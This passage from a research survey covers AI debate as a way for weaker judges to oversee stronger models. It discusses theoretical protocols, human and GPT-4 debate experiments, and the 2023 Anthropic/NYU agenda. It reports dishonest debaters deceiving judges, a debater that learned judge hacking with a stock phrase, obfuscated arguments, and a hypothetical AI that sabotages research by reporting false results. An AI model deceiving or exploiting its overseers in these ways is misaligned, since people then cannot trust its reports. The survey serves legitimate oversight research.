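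| What Alice claims | Lies needed if the conclusion is false | Bob's chance of drawing one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support it, majority decides | 50 | 51% | 2 |
| 66 of 99 papers support it, majority decides | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, majority decides | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof hold, each is needed | 1 | 1% | 99 |

When sub-claims differ in importance, Bob gives each one a weight, chosen so that any set of lies large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to the weights that give this sum, his chance of picking a lie is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. For the 66 papers, each has a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is about 3.9.

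Recursion multiplies these probabilities across rounds. Suppose each paper's support rests on 99 further sub-claims, and each of those on 99 more, so that the tree has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. Bob moves towards a false one with a probability of at least 1/4 in each round, and so reaches one after three rounds with a probability of at least 1/64. A single run could miss most lies, but 191 runs expose a wrong answer with a probability of at least 95%, and each run needs only one human judgement. If Alice is honest and her splits are robust, she wins every run.

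Bob has to understand how the sub-claims combine, compute the weights and draw, but he doesn't need to know anything about statistics or the papers. An ordinary computer program could therefore play his part whenever the rule for combining sub-claims is simple and explicit.

### A stronger guarantee and its limit

Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her payoff, but when Alice changes her strategy, Bob may have to change his in complicated ways. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice could still do well by lying on a few of them.

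In the 2026 protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob can use the same drawing rule against every Alice. On every individual question, a wrong answer also has at least the stated chance of being exposed. Li and colleagues expect these conditions to make training much more stable. That seems right for Bob, who has almost nothing to learn, but Alice still has to learn from a penalty she receives in perhaps one debate out of 64.

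They also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, something one can question but not look inside. This holds even if Bob is honest, he and the judge both see Alice's entire tree, and they can choose each question in light of earlier answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any plan of questioning there is some set of bottom claims that would reverse the conclusion and that the plan would probably miss. To be right 95% of the time with ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob and the judge together need at least 58 questions. The protocol uses 191, about 3.3 times this lower bound.

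Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement, which is consistent with the lower bound because the bound also counts the questions that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. Bob may have to go through all 970,299 bottom claims to find the one worth showing to a person.

To get past this limit, a protocol would have to use something the proof leaves out. Li and colleagues suggest using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice. The other way would be to look inside the black box of human judgement, as some classical results in complexity theory do with computer programs. Li and colleagues think this is implausible, since it would more or less require reading the code that produces the judgement.

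### A first attempt at training

These results describe what ideal players would do. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate. Alice and Bob started as separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Alice defended an answer to a reading question from QuALITY, and commercial models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) replaced the human judge. Training lasted up to 100 steps. Bob learned to match the judge's verdicts on the sub-claims, while Alice learned by reinforcement learning and was updated only every fifth step so that Bob had time to adapt.

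Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and Alice's behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and training the largest for 120 steps took four days. In a debate Guan and Hou print from the 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims have little to do with the claims they are supposed to support, and Bob rates everything close to 50% even though Bob's prompt includes the passage.

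The causes reinforced each other. Nothing in the training forced Alice to produce sub-claims that settled the claim above them. Verdicts on loosely related sub-claims were noisy, weak evidence about the original answer, so Bob could not learn sensible probabilities from them. Alice was rewarded for spotting Bob's errors, but because the verdicts were so noisy, there were no consistent errors for her to spot.

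Guan and Hou's evidence is too thin to support their conclusion that the failure is structural and not explained by lack of scale. All three models were very small by 2026 standards, and when a model hardly changes in training, the experiment can't show what behavior the incentives would produce. They also kept the debates shallow and never planted a hidden flaw, so they did not test the protocol's main purpose. They describe two baselines, a single model and an ordinary recursive debate, but report no final accuracy for either.

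The experiment does establish that it is hard to split a claim into sub-claims that settle it, a skill the theory's theorems assume Alice has. Guan and Hou now recommend checking the judge's reliability first, then collecting coherent splits, then training Bob alone, and finally training the two models together.

### Which honest arguments get no verdict

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of excluded arguments. If a proof has 99 necessary steps, its sensitivity is 99, however certain each step is. The same is true of any long computation. When the dishonest debater of 2018 splits a range of numbers and counts the primes in each half, both counts have to be right, so each split has a sensitivity of 2. After four such splits, Bob has a 1/16 chance of reaching the error among 16 numbers, the same as if he picked a number at random. Recursion saves work only when the sensitivity is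 well below the number of sub-claims.

Contracts are fragile too, if one comma can change what a company owes. The later protocols therefore handle contracts badly, although contracts were the example that motivated doubly-efficient debate. These protocols also do badly on narrow majorities, such as the 50 papers out of 99, and on programs in which every function has to work.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defends the restriction by arguing that human judgements are imprecise, and that we should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact values of many such judgements. This argument is persuasive for the 50 papers, because nobody should be confident about a majority of one if raters misread even 2% of papers. It is much less persuasive for a proof, whose steps can be practically certain. The paper suggests that debaters supply proofs in Lean, a language in which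 a computer can check every step, and debate only the claims that are hard to formalise.

Alice can sometimes rebuild an argument so that it doesn't depend on any single step. If a program has overlapping tests, for example, the argument that it works can hold even when one test is in doubt. The protocols require only that Alice find one robust way to split the claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose another kind of redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless raters but doesn't change the structure of the argument, so a proof that depends on step 12 still depends on it after five people confirm that step.

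Their main result raises a more basic doubt about whether debate needs two debaters. If a computation gives the same result even when a small share of the human answers is wrong, a single AI system can prove the result to a judge who makes a few spot checks. Most of the protection then comes from excluding fragile arguments rather than from the contest between debaters. Bob's simple role in the October protocol also suggests this. But the two results cover different cases. Li and colleagues note that the single-prover method needs the whole computation fixed in advance, while their own lets Alice split claims as the debate goes on. Their method also lets Bob look harder at the sub-claims that matter most.

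A designer can also raise the limit on sensitivity, which allows more fragile arguments but can make lies harder to expose. With a limit of 50, the debate can include the claim about 50 papers, but over three rounds Bob's chance of exposing a lie may fall to 1 in 125,000 per run.

The October rules penalize honest debaters whose arguments stay above the sensitivity limit. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim. Alice loses at once if she reports this, but if she exaggerates and says 66, she passes the sensitivity check, and Bob has only a 24% chance of drawing one of the 16 false sub-claims. Repeated runs will nearly always expose the exaggeration, but the honest report will still lose. Training on such questions would teach a model to make weak evidence look strong, unless the rules allow Alice to decline to answer and reward that more than a loss.

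Brown-Cohen and Irving say that prover-estimator debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because dishonest arguments fail with or without it. How much usefulness is lost depends on how common fragile questions are, which nobody has measured. The size of this loss matters for a 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues of how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. The system in their example does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection, and could sabotage the work by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that continued training keeps the system honest in use, and that the few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

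Stability matters for the second point. Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so the sketch compares them with an ideal procedure that would follow every branch of every argument and ask people about each one. Training can only approximate this procedure, so the developer must show that small deviations from it would rarely change an answer. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support that claim and left the space for evidence empty. Another space is for a mathematical proof that the debate protocol approximates the ideal procedure. The preprint that was supposed to provide this proof contained the error that the 2026 version corrects.

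Buhl and colleagues chose AI research as the setting partly because they expected people to have fewer systematic biases there. But a good researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may rest on experience with many examples, and may not break down into sub-claims. They also warn that a false argument could pass by shifting the meaning of a word between sub-claims, because prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination.

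## Letting the judge ask questions

Judge questioning lets the judge take part between turns, whereas in a recursive debate the judge stays silent until the debaters have reduced the dispute to one small claim. The judge can say which answer looks more likely so far, ask for an explanation or a quotation, tell a debater which objection to answer and, in some versions, decide when the debate ends. The debaters don't discard earlier parts of the argument, so the judge assesses the whole linear transcript.

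Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes its story, because the questions go to a saved copy of the debater that does not know where the later attack will come. The judge questions the live debaters, who do know. If the judge of the iceberg debate asks whether "the iceberg" includes the trapped air, the dishonest debater can give whichever answer helps at that moment. Questions from the judge are better at exposing the judge's own confusion. A judge may believe that a floating iceberg displaces its full volume of water, and neither debater will think to correct this unless the judge mentions it.

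Letting the judge ask questions is not enough to make debate reliable. The judges in OpenAI's later 2019 debates could talk to the debaters, but the free-text debates were still unreliable.

### Two experiments with silent judges

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested about the shortest debate possible. Freelance writers read a QuALITY story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three excerpts as evidence. Neither side saw what the other had written. The judges, 194 crowd workers, then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the whole story available. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they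 mistrusted the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they did not respond to each other. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers added a counter-argument for each side. The team also kept only the top 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With only the excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when judges were paid under rules that favoured abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

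A judge who can search the story has little reason to rely on anyone's argument about it, so these experiments are a weak test of whether debate can help supervise an expert. They do show that two opposing essays and a rebuttal are not enough to improve on well-chosen evidence.

### How the New York University debates worked

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judge, let the debate run for as long as the judge wanted, and gave the judge a turn in every round. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from the university's debate team.

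1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and states a probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge writes questions or comments and updates the probabilities, which both debaters can see.
4. The judge either ends the debate or asks for another round, in which the debaters reply one after the other.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge stops.

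Each turn could run to 750 characters, and up to 250 characters of a debater's turn could be verified quotations from the story. The software showed the judge a round only after both debaters had finished writing, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay would have given them away.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who answers 50–50 and stops at once scores −1, and a perfect score is 0. Without the penalty for continuing, a patient judge could have the debaters quote the entire story. The penalty is small enough that continuing often raises the expected score. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure expects to score −0.469 by stopping. If another round would raise that confidence to 92%, the expected score before the penalty rises to −0.402,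 a gain of 0.067, which is more than the 0.05 penalty.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer, with no penalty for the length of the debate. A penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to do so quickly, perhaps by arguing badly.

One debate that Michael and colleagues picked out as an illustration shows how the judge's turn can expose a misreading. The question was why a Russian spy in a science-fiction story sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge leaned 70–30 towards the wrong answer, explaining that the honest debater seemed to have no evidence about arms. The honest debater pointed out that one of the quotations mentioned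 them. The judge admitted the mistake, moved to 60–40 in favour of the right answer, and asked how selling someone arms could frame them. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the right answer. A silent judge might have kept the misreading to the end, since neither debater had any reason to suspect it.

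### Results with students and with GPT-4

The team collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023. Judges asked questions and decided when to stop in the consultancies too.

| | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

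The 10-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.04). Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. In every other condition, the average judge would have scored better by giving 50–50 odds at the start and ending the session there. The team attributes this to the penalty for extra rounds, each of which gave these judges almost no information. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

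GPT-4's results have more to do with its weakness as a debater than with the rules. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the students did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was already in the transcript. Judges reported that asking for new quotations often didn't help. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of consultancies when it defended the wrong answer but in only 74% when it defended the right one. Participants learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story, which could reveal the right answer. A stronger model would be less likely to reveal the answer that way.

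Michael and colleagues then examined the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. One debate could have several faults.

- In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.
- In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater.
- In 33%, the judge stopped too soon. Most of these judges stopped after a single round, and the rest right after changing their minds, before anyone could respond to their new reasoning.
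- In 29%, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition of the judge's.

Letting the judge stop the debate therefore saves time but also leads to errors. The team suspects that the time and effort of judging another round discouraged judges from continuing, on top of the official penalty. It suggests requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind. In consultancies, by contrast, 52% of the wrong verdicts were cases where the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

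### Why the questions cannot take the credit

Michael and colleagues think that three differences explain why their debates helped and the earlier ones did not. A debater who may always face another round has more reason not to lie. The judge can ask for clarification. And a judge who cannot open the story has to depend on the debaters. All three changed together, so comparing the studies can't show how much the questions contributed. Their study also used practised student debaters instead of freelance writers, and its judges got feedback after every debate and discussed their mistakes in regular meetings.

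The comparison between debate and consultancy doesn't isolate the questions either, because judges asked them in both. It measures the value of an opponent.

The closest thing to a test of judge questions was an early trial in which the judge gave no input and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters could not tell whether they had refuted a point to the judge's satisfaction, and their opponents could bait them into arguing it again. Nobody addressed the judges' basic misunderstandings. The debates also often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. These problems are good reasons to expect questions to help, but the team reports no accuracy figures for the trial.

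### The same debate with and without questions

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made the missing comparison between debates with and without judge participation. This study also hid QuALITY stories from the judge, but all its debaters were AI models. The judge read a finished transcript in "static" debates and could ask questions or comment between rounds in "interactive" ones. Every debate lasted exactly three rounds, so the judge in an interactive debate could intervene twice. The team did not let judges stop early, partly because the judges in New York had so often done so.

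In the main test, 21 trained people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, across static and interactive versions of both debate and consultancy. Their accuracy was identical in static and interactive debates. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let judges direct a debate towards what they are most unsure about. They also ran interactive debates on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo asking the debaters questions. Every AI judge they tried was less accurate in these debates than in static ones.

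The result for human judges doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If the verdicts were divided evenly among the four protocols, each had about 240, and a true difference of five percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Judges also had limited room to improve, since they were right in 88% of debates, and people who read a whole QuALITY story with no time limit are right on about 89% of hard questions, perhaps somewhat more on the especially clear ones used here. Two interventions in a transcript of at most 900 words may also be too few to matter, whereas judges in New York could keep asking until they were satisfied.

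But the errors suggest a more basic reason, which is that judges who have never seen the story can't ask for a passage they don't know exists. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often leaving out a passage that would have settled the matter. The honest debater failed to address a judge's question in only 5% of these debates, although this figure includes static debates, in which judges couldn't ask questions.

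An opponent who has read the story can supply what the judge doesn't know to ask for. This would explain why questions seem to matter more in consultancy, where there is no opponent. Adding rounds made AI judges more accurate in consultancy but not in debate. Khan and colleagues suspect that further questions made the judge less likely to go along with the consultant. Human judges still did worse in consultancy than in debate, with 78% accuracy, and in 74% of their mistakes they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If a consultant says that the story contains nothing more on the subject, the judge can't tell whether that is true.

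Much of Khan and colleagues' evidence for debate came from experiments in which the judge asked no questions. AI judges, which only read the arguments, were right 76% of the time in debates and 54% in consultancies, compared with 48% when they saw only the question. The team also made the debaters more persuasive with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several arguments and a second model picks the one most likely to convince the judge. Stronger selection made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate, because in debate it helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

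These gains depend on verified quotations. When debaters could argue but not quote, AI judges did worse, because a dishonest debater could invent another story. In the team's earlier attempts, GPT-4 debated general-knowledge questions before a weaker model, with no hidden text, and the weaker model's answers did not improve.

### Later experiments

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison, though several are relevant to it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of these judges were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. Judges could question either debater in each of three rounds, and could also question the single consultant used for comparison. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Questioning the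 consultant did particularly little for judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%. When the consultant argued against a correct belief of theirs, they abandoned it in about 60% of cases.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the consultancies included questions from a judge, whereas people just read the debates. Debate still raised accuracy, while accuracy after consultancy was 48.8%, slightly below the 51.3% at which those judges had started. Kenton and colleagues also had the judge ask questions only in consultancy in their 2024 study. If questions help, such designs favour consultancy, which makes debate's advantage in Carro's experiment more convincing. These designs also make it harder to argue that debate needs a questioner.

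### What a question gives away

A judge who explains a doubt helps the honest debater resolve it, but also tells the dishonest debater what to work on. In the New York debates, both sides saw the judge's probabilities change after every round, so a dishonest debater could see which tactics were working. If a vague appeal to common sense raises the judge's probability for the wrong answer from 50% to 65%, the debater has reason to make more such appeals. Nearly a third of the wrong verdicts involved false intuitions, but no experiment has measured how many of those intuitions the judge's own remarks had revealed. A designer could let the judge ask questions but hide the probabilities, which would limit what the dishonest debater learns.

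Dishonest experts can also exploit a judge's wish for a helpful answer. In feedback meetings, the participants in New York concluded that a dishonest consultant should look cooperative and, when asked for evidence on the other side, could say that the text has none. They advised judges not to trust debaters merely for engaging with them. Better tactics were to ask for the lines around a quotation, request passages from parts of the story that nobody had mentioned, or describe how the opposite answer might be true and see how the expert tried to disprove it. Experts cannot prepare for requests for passages picked at random.

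Each answer also affects what the judge asks next, so a debater who brings up a puzzling but irrelevant detail may draw a question about it and use up a round. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses this problem for a person questioning a single model. In its protocol, the person accepts an answer only if it passes certain checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. Because the model can steer the conversation, that limit has to hold no matter how the dialogue has gone. Nobody can offer such a guarantee for free-form questions in a debate about a story.

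### Skilled judges and the cost of a questioner

Some judges were much more accurate than others. The two best judges in New York were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, so the rest must have done considerably worse than the overall 84%. In an interactive debate, a weak judge can both steer the debaters towards side issues and misjudge the result.

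Clear rules announced by the judge might help. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, suggests that judges should accept arguments only from debaters who follow rules the judge has set, with the opponent helping to enforce them. For example, a judge might announce that an unanswered objection will count against whoever ignored it. Evasion is then penalised, and the judge doesn't have to notice every instance alone. The judge must still be able to recognise a real answer, which OpenAI's judges found hard when the subject was physics.

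Letting the judge ask questions also slows the debate, which has to wait for the judge after every round, and the transcript reflects what that one person wanted to know. A static transcript can go to any number of readers. Khan and colleagues found that combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Combining six verdicts takes six people's time, but it clearly improved accuracy, while questions had not. On this evidence, a developer with human hours to spare should add more readers before letting judges ask questions.

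In training, waiting is a serious obstacle, because models learn from very large numbers of debates and no human can sit in on them all. The developer would need an AI questioner, and the one Khan and colleagues tried, GPT-4-Turbo, made verdicts worse. It is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so a current model might ask more useful questions. The questioner would still have to ask what a human judge would want to know, and its mistakes would affect both the arguments and the rewards. Michael expected in 2024 that debate would need as much human feedback as developers already put into RLHF. When Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate in 2026, they used fixed turns and a judge that only read the debate. For a weaker judge, they gave the first debater another turn to reply, which made up for part of the weakness without requiring any questions.

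## Leaving the structure to be learned: the Anthropic and NYU proposal of 2023

Each time dishonest debaters found a trick, OpenAI's team added a rule. In early 2023, Sam Bowman, who worked with both New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, and Tamera Lanham of Anthropic drafted an agenda with almost no rules about how to argue. Instead, the judge learns from practice which arguments to trust, and the debaters learn what convinces that judge.

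Ansh Radhakrishnan, another Anthropic researcher, quotes the draft in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* and reports the first experiments based on it. The draft was about nine months old by then, and Radhakrishnan warns readers not to take it as an exact plan. Bowman and Lanham want a less capable judge to be able to learn anything a more capable debater could fully justify to it. Each of the six features of their agenda replaces something in the recursive rules of 2019.

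| | OpenAI's rules of 2019 | Proposal of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Each debater builds and defends its own case | The question comes with two answers, one for each debater |
| Structure | Fixed rounds, character limits, cross-examination | None imposed |
| What the judge assesses | The last disputed claim | The whole transcript |
| Judge | Follows written instructions | Trains on questions with known answers |
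| Debaters | Meant to learn by self-play before a judge with fixed instructions | Learn by self-play while the judge is also learning |
| Outcome | Whoever wins the last round wins the debate | The judge may leave the debate undecided |

### Two answers, assigned in advance

In the 2018 game, debaters chose their own answers and could choose the same one. Assigning them different answers guarantees a disagreement, and any multiple-choice test with an answer key can supply training questions. But somebody has to write the two answers, and if both are wrong, the judge can only reward a wrong answer. Michael said in 2024 that researchers had done little work on how choosing between two wrong answers could still push a model in the right direction.

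One debater also has to defend a falsehood. When Bowman presented the agenda in December 2023 in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, an audience member asked why debate shouldn't work like peer review, where authors defend a claim they believe and a reviewer tests it. Bowman replied that people can usually assume an author believes the claim, but researchers shouldn't assume this about a model. A closer comparison is a criminal trial, where courts hear both sides because everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. Bowman expected debates on open-ended questions to give models more freedom to choose which version of a claim to defend.

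Models can be bad at defending falsehoods. The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes two small pilots in which people who couldn't program had to judge what a piece of code would output. One function counted the sentences beginning with "I", and its input was "Hello world". A GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, 1, by appealing to an "abstract logic" inside the function, but the judge recognized that the argument was false. On easy code, Claude 3 Opus often refused to defend the wrong answer or switched sides. On harder code it refused less often but made mistakes even when defending the right answer. Judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies, so opponents had few successful lies to expose. The team dropped the project in that form but did not treat the result as evidence against debate. That's reasonable, but assigning sides still requires a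 model that can mislead competently, and developers mostly train their models not to mislead.

### No rules for arguing

The agenda leaves out the fixed rounds, character limits and cross-examination, so a designer doesn't have to foresee every trick. Bowman and Lanham expect the norms of debate to develop as the judge and the debaters learn from each other. For example, an inexperienced judge may not mind when a debater ignores an awkward question, but then finds out that this debater was defending the wrong answer. After enough cases like this, the judge distrusts anyone who ignores a question, so debaters can no longer win by doing it.

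The free-text debates of 2019 are a reason to doubt this, since they had few rules and dishonest debaters exploited that. The agenda might do better because it calls for much more training of judges than OpenAI's team described. But training may not help with Barnes's example of two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. A judge who knows no physics can learn that an ignored question is a bad sign, but has to understand some physics to notice that a fluent reply about buoyancy doesn't answer the question.

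Bowman keeps one rule, that debaters must support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a link to a scientific paper or a program the judge can run. Bowman suggests that without this rule, models trained only to win would soon make things up. The agenda is therefore more structured than its description suggests, and the experiments with hidden stories relied heavily on the rule.

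### Reading the whole argument

In the 2023 agenda, the judge reads one linear transcript from beginning to end, whereas the judge of a recursive debate checks one small claim and takes the rest on trust. Bowman and Lanham expect reading the whole transcript to make debate less brittle. An honest debater who words one claim badly can correct it, and the judge can weigh the mistake against everything else in the transcript.

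Bowman also wants the judge to depend less on how well the debaters perform. At the December talk, someone asked what would happen if both AI systems were confidently wrong because neither had the right theory. Bowman answered that the judge has to check the evidence and the logic rather than just pick the side that seems to be doing better. He said a successful case would often be "pretty close to a proof". Such checks protect against a shared error only if it leaves a gap that the judge can notice, and the judge usually knows less than the debaters.

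Bowman and Lanham concede that when the entire argument is judged, some questions take an extreme amount of work to resolve and others are perhaps impossible. Bowman's example is an answer that can be proved only by listing an exponential number of cases, the kind of argument recursion was meant to handle. If such questions turn out to be central to safety, Bowman said, researchers will have to return to the original proposal's approach and solve its remaining theoretical problems.

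### Training the judge along with the debaters

Under the 2019 rules, judges followed instructions, such as assuming that exactly one debater was honest. The agenda's judge instead practises on questions whose answers the experimenters know, and finds out after each verdict whether it was right. Meanwhile, the debaters train by self-play, with rewards that depend on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of one answer, the debater defending it receives a small reward and the opponent a small penalty.

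Training the judge can remove weaknesses that the debaters have learned to exploit. In early runs with a frozen judge, one that isn't trained alongside the debaters, Radhakrishnan saw a simple case of judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. The debater learned to begin its arguments for wrong answers by saying that the right answer might seem correct "at first glance", but a closer look favoured the other one. This stock phrase swayed the judge whatever the question was. The trick stopped being a problem once the judge was training too.

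Bowman worried about blind spots, meaning kinds of argument that people keep getting wrong however often someone corrects them. An audience member suggested that debaters trained against human judges would learn to hide their errors in these blind spots. Bowman replied that debate would be a tool for a small group of heavily trained judges, not a product for the public, and that careful judges probably learn to resist any fallacy eventually. If some fallacies are too deep for training to overcome, he said, "none of this works."

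The experiment by Liu and colleagues with manipulative speeches doesn't show whether training removes a bias, because each person judged only one dialogue and had no chance to learn from a mistake. To find out, somebody would have to show the same judges many such speeches and tell them each time whether they had been fooled.

### Leaving a debate undecided

The agenda's judge may also decline to choose a side. Bowman describes a debate in which one side is clear and cooperative and answers every objection, but the judge stays at 50–50 because that side has not given a complete case for its answer. Bowman accepts many debates ending this way, as long as the judge is right whenever they do reach a verdict.

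Bowman and Lanham intended this rule partly as a remedy for obfuscated arguments. If a judge has to choose, they may accept an argument that hides one false claim among a thousand, but a judge who may abstain can refuse it because nobody has checked every claim. The judge can refuse an honest argument with a thousand claims for the same reason, so the rule stops obfuscated arguments from producing wrong verdicts without helping anyone tell them from honest ones.

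Suppose the judge can check the winning argument completely in 60 out of 100 debates, and the arguments in the other 40 are too long to check completely. If the judge is always right about the 60 and can only guess about the 40, the results are as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge must choose | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Judge may abstain | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If an undecided debate counts as half right, both judges score 80 on average. Somebody who has to act on each answer should still much prefer the second judge, who makes no errors, but the choice doesn't matter to somebody who cares only about the average.

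Radhakrishnan made a similar point in the comments on the update, after a reader asked why the judge in the experiments always had to pick an answer. The main reason was simplicity. Letting the judge abstain makes it harder for a dishonest debater to win, because the honest debater must fail to rebut the dishonest case, and the judge must also find the dishonest case sufficient and the honest one insufficient. But it also makes the honest debater's job "significantly harder". Radhakrishnan was willing to accept this to some degree, because debate already assumes that honesty has a built-in advantage. That defence is weak when a debater uses obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater has then lost that advantage.

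Radhakrishnan also doubted that the rule was necessary. The Anthropic team mainly saw debate as a method for low-stakes settings, where average performance matters and no single mistake is a disaster. In the December talk, Bowman instead described using debate as a last resort to check that a system is safe or that other methods of getting truthful answers work. One confident error could be very harmful there, so the designer's decision about abstention should depend on which use the debate serves.

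Abstention also changes the debaters' incentives. At 50–50 neither side gains or loses, which suits a dishonest debater who would otherwise lose. A debater who can't make its own case convincing can still try to make the honest case look incomplete, for example by raising another doubt whenever the judge seems satisfied. OpenAI's team penalized debaters for choosing where the debate went next because it feared this kind of stalling. None of the six features includes such a penalty. A judge could learn to ignore pointless doubts only if it could recognize them.

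The human debates at NYU give some idea of how much the rule could help. Judges there were wrong about 16% of the time, but according to Bowman's talk they were confidently wrong on only 6% or 7% of questions. A cautious judge might therefore have left more than half of the wrong verdicts undecided. That judge would also have left undecided some correct verdicts they were unsure about.

### Norms for questions without an answer key

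A trained judge is useful only if what it has learned still applies to questions whose answers nobody knows. Bowman called this kind of transfer "a big open question".

Radhakrishnan proposed a way to test whether the norms carry over to new tasks. Researchers would first train a judge and debaters on many tasks with reliable answers. They would then freeze the judge and continue training the debaters on a new task, whose answers the researchers know but don't show to the judge. If the norms carry over, the judge should become reliable on the new task as the debaters' arguments improve.

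The judge has to be frozen at that point because there are no answers to train it on. This recreates the conditions in which the debater learned its "at first glance" trick: the debaters keep searching for weaknesses in the judge, which is no longer corrected when it is fooled. Problems might appear only in a longer run on the new task, so the test should continue well past the point where accuracy first rises.

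Some norms are more likely than others to carry over to new tasks. "Don't rely on a quotation you can't check" makes sense in almost any debate. "The side with more quotations is usually right" may be true of stories but useless in mathematics, and a judge trained only on stories has no way to tell that this norm doesn't apply everywhere. Training on more varied tasks should help, which is one reason Radhakrishnan considered the lack of suitable tasks the biggest obstacle to progress.

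Good norms also can't make up for a judge's lack of ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debates about code and logic and found that debate improved on their baselines when the weaker judge was above a certain level of capability. A judge that is above this level on the training questions may fall below it on harder ones.

The code pilots at NYU came close to testing whether people carry habits from one kind of debate to another, because the five judges had previously worked on Khan and colleagues' debates about stories. The judges adapted to debates about code with little new instruction and reached the correct verdict in 16 of 20. But they did even better with a lone consultant, so this result doesn't show that habits learned from the story debates helped.

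Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) treats as open the closely related question of easy-to-hard generalization, which is whether a model trained only on problems easy enough for developers to be sure of the answers will also do well on hard ones. This method is attractive when people make systematic errors on the hard problems, because a model trained on their verdicts may learn to exploit those errors. Training a debate judge on checkable questions relies on the same kind of generalization.

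### The set-up with Claude 2

Radhakrishnan's experiments were meant only to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2, released by Anthropic in 2023, were good enough for research on debate. The judge had to answer questions from QuALITY without seeing the story. Radhakrishnan reduced each question from four answers to two, used 1,586 questions for training and kept another 500, chosen at random, for testing.

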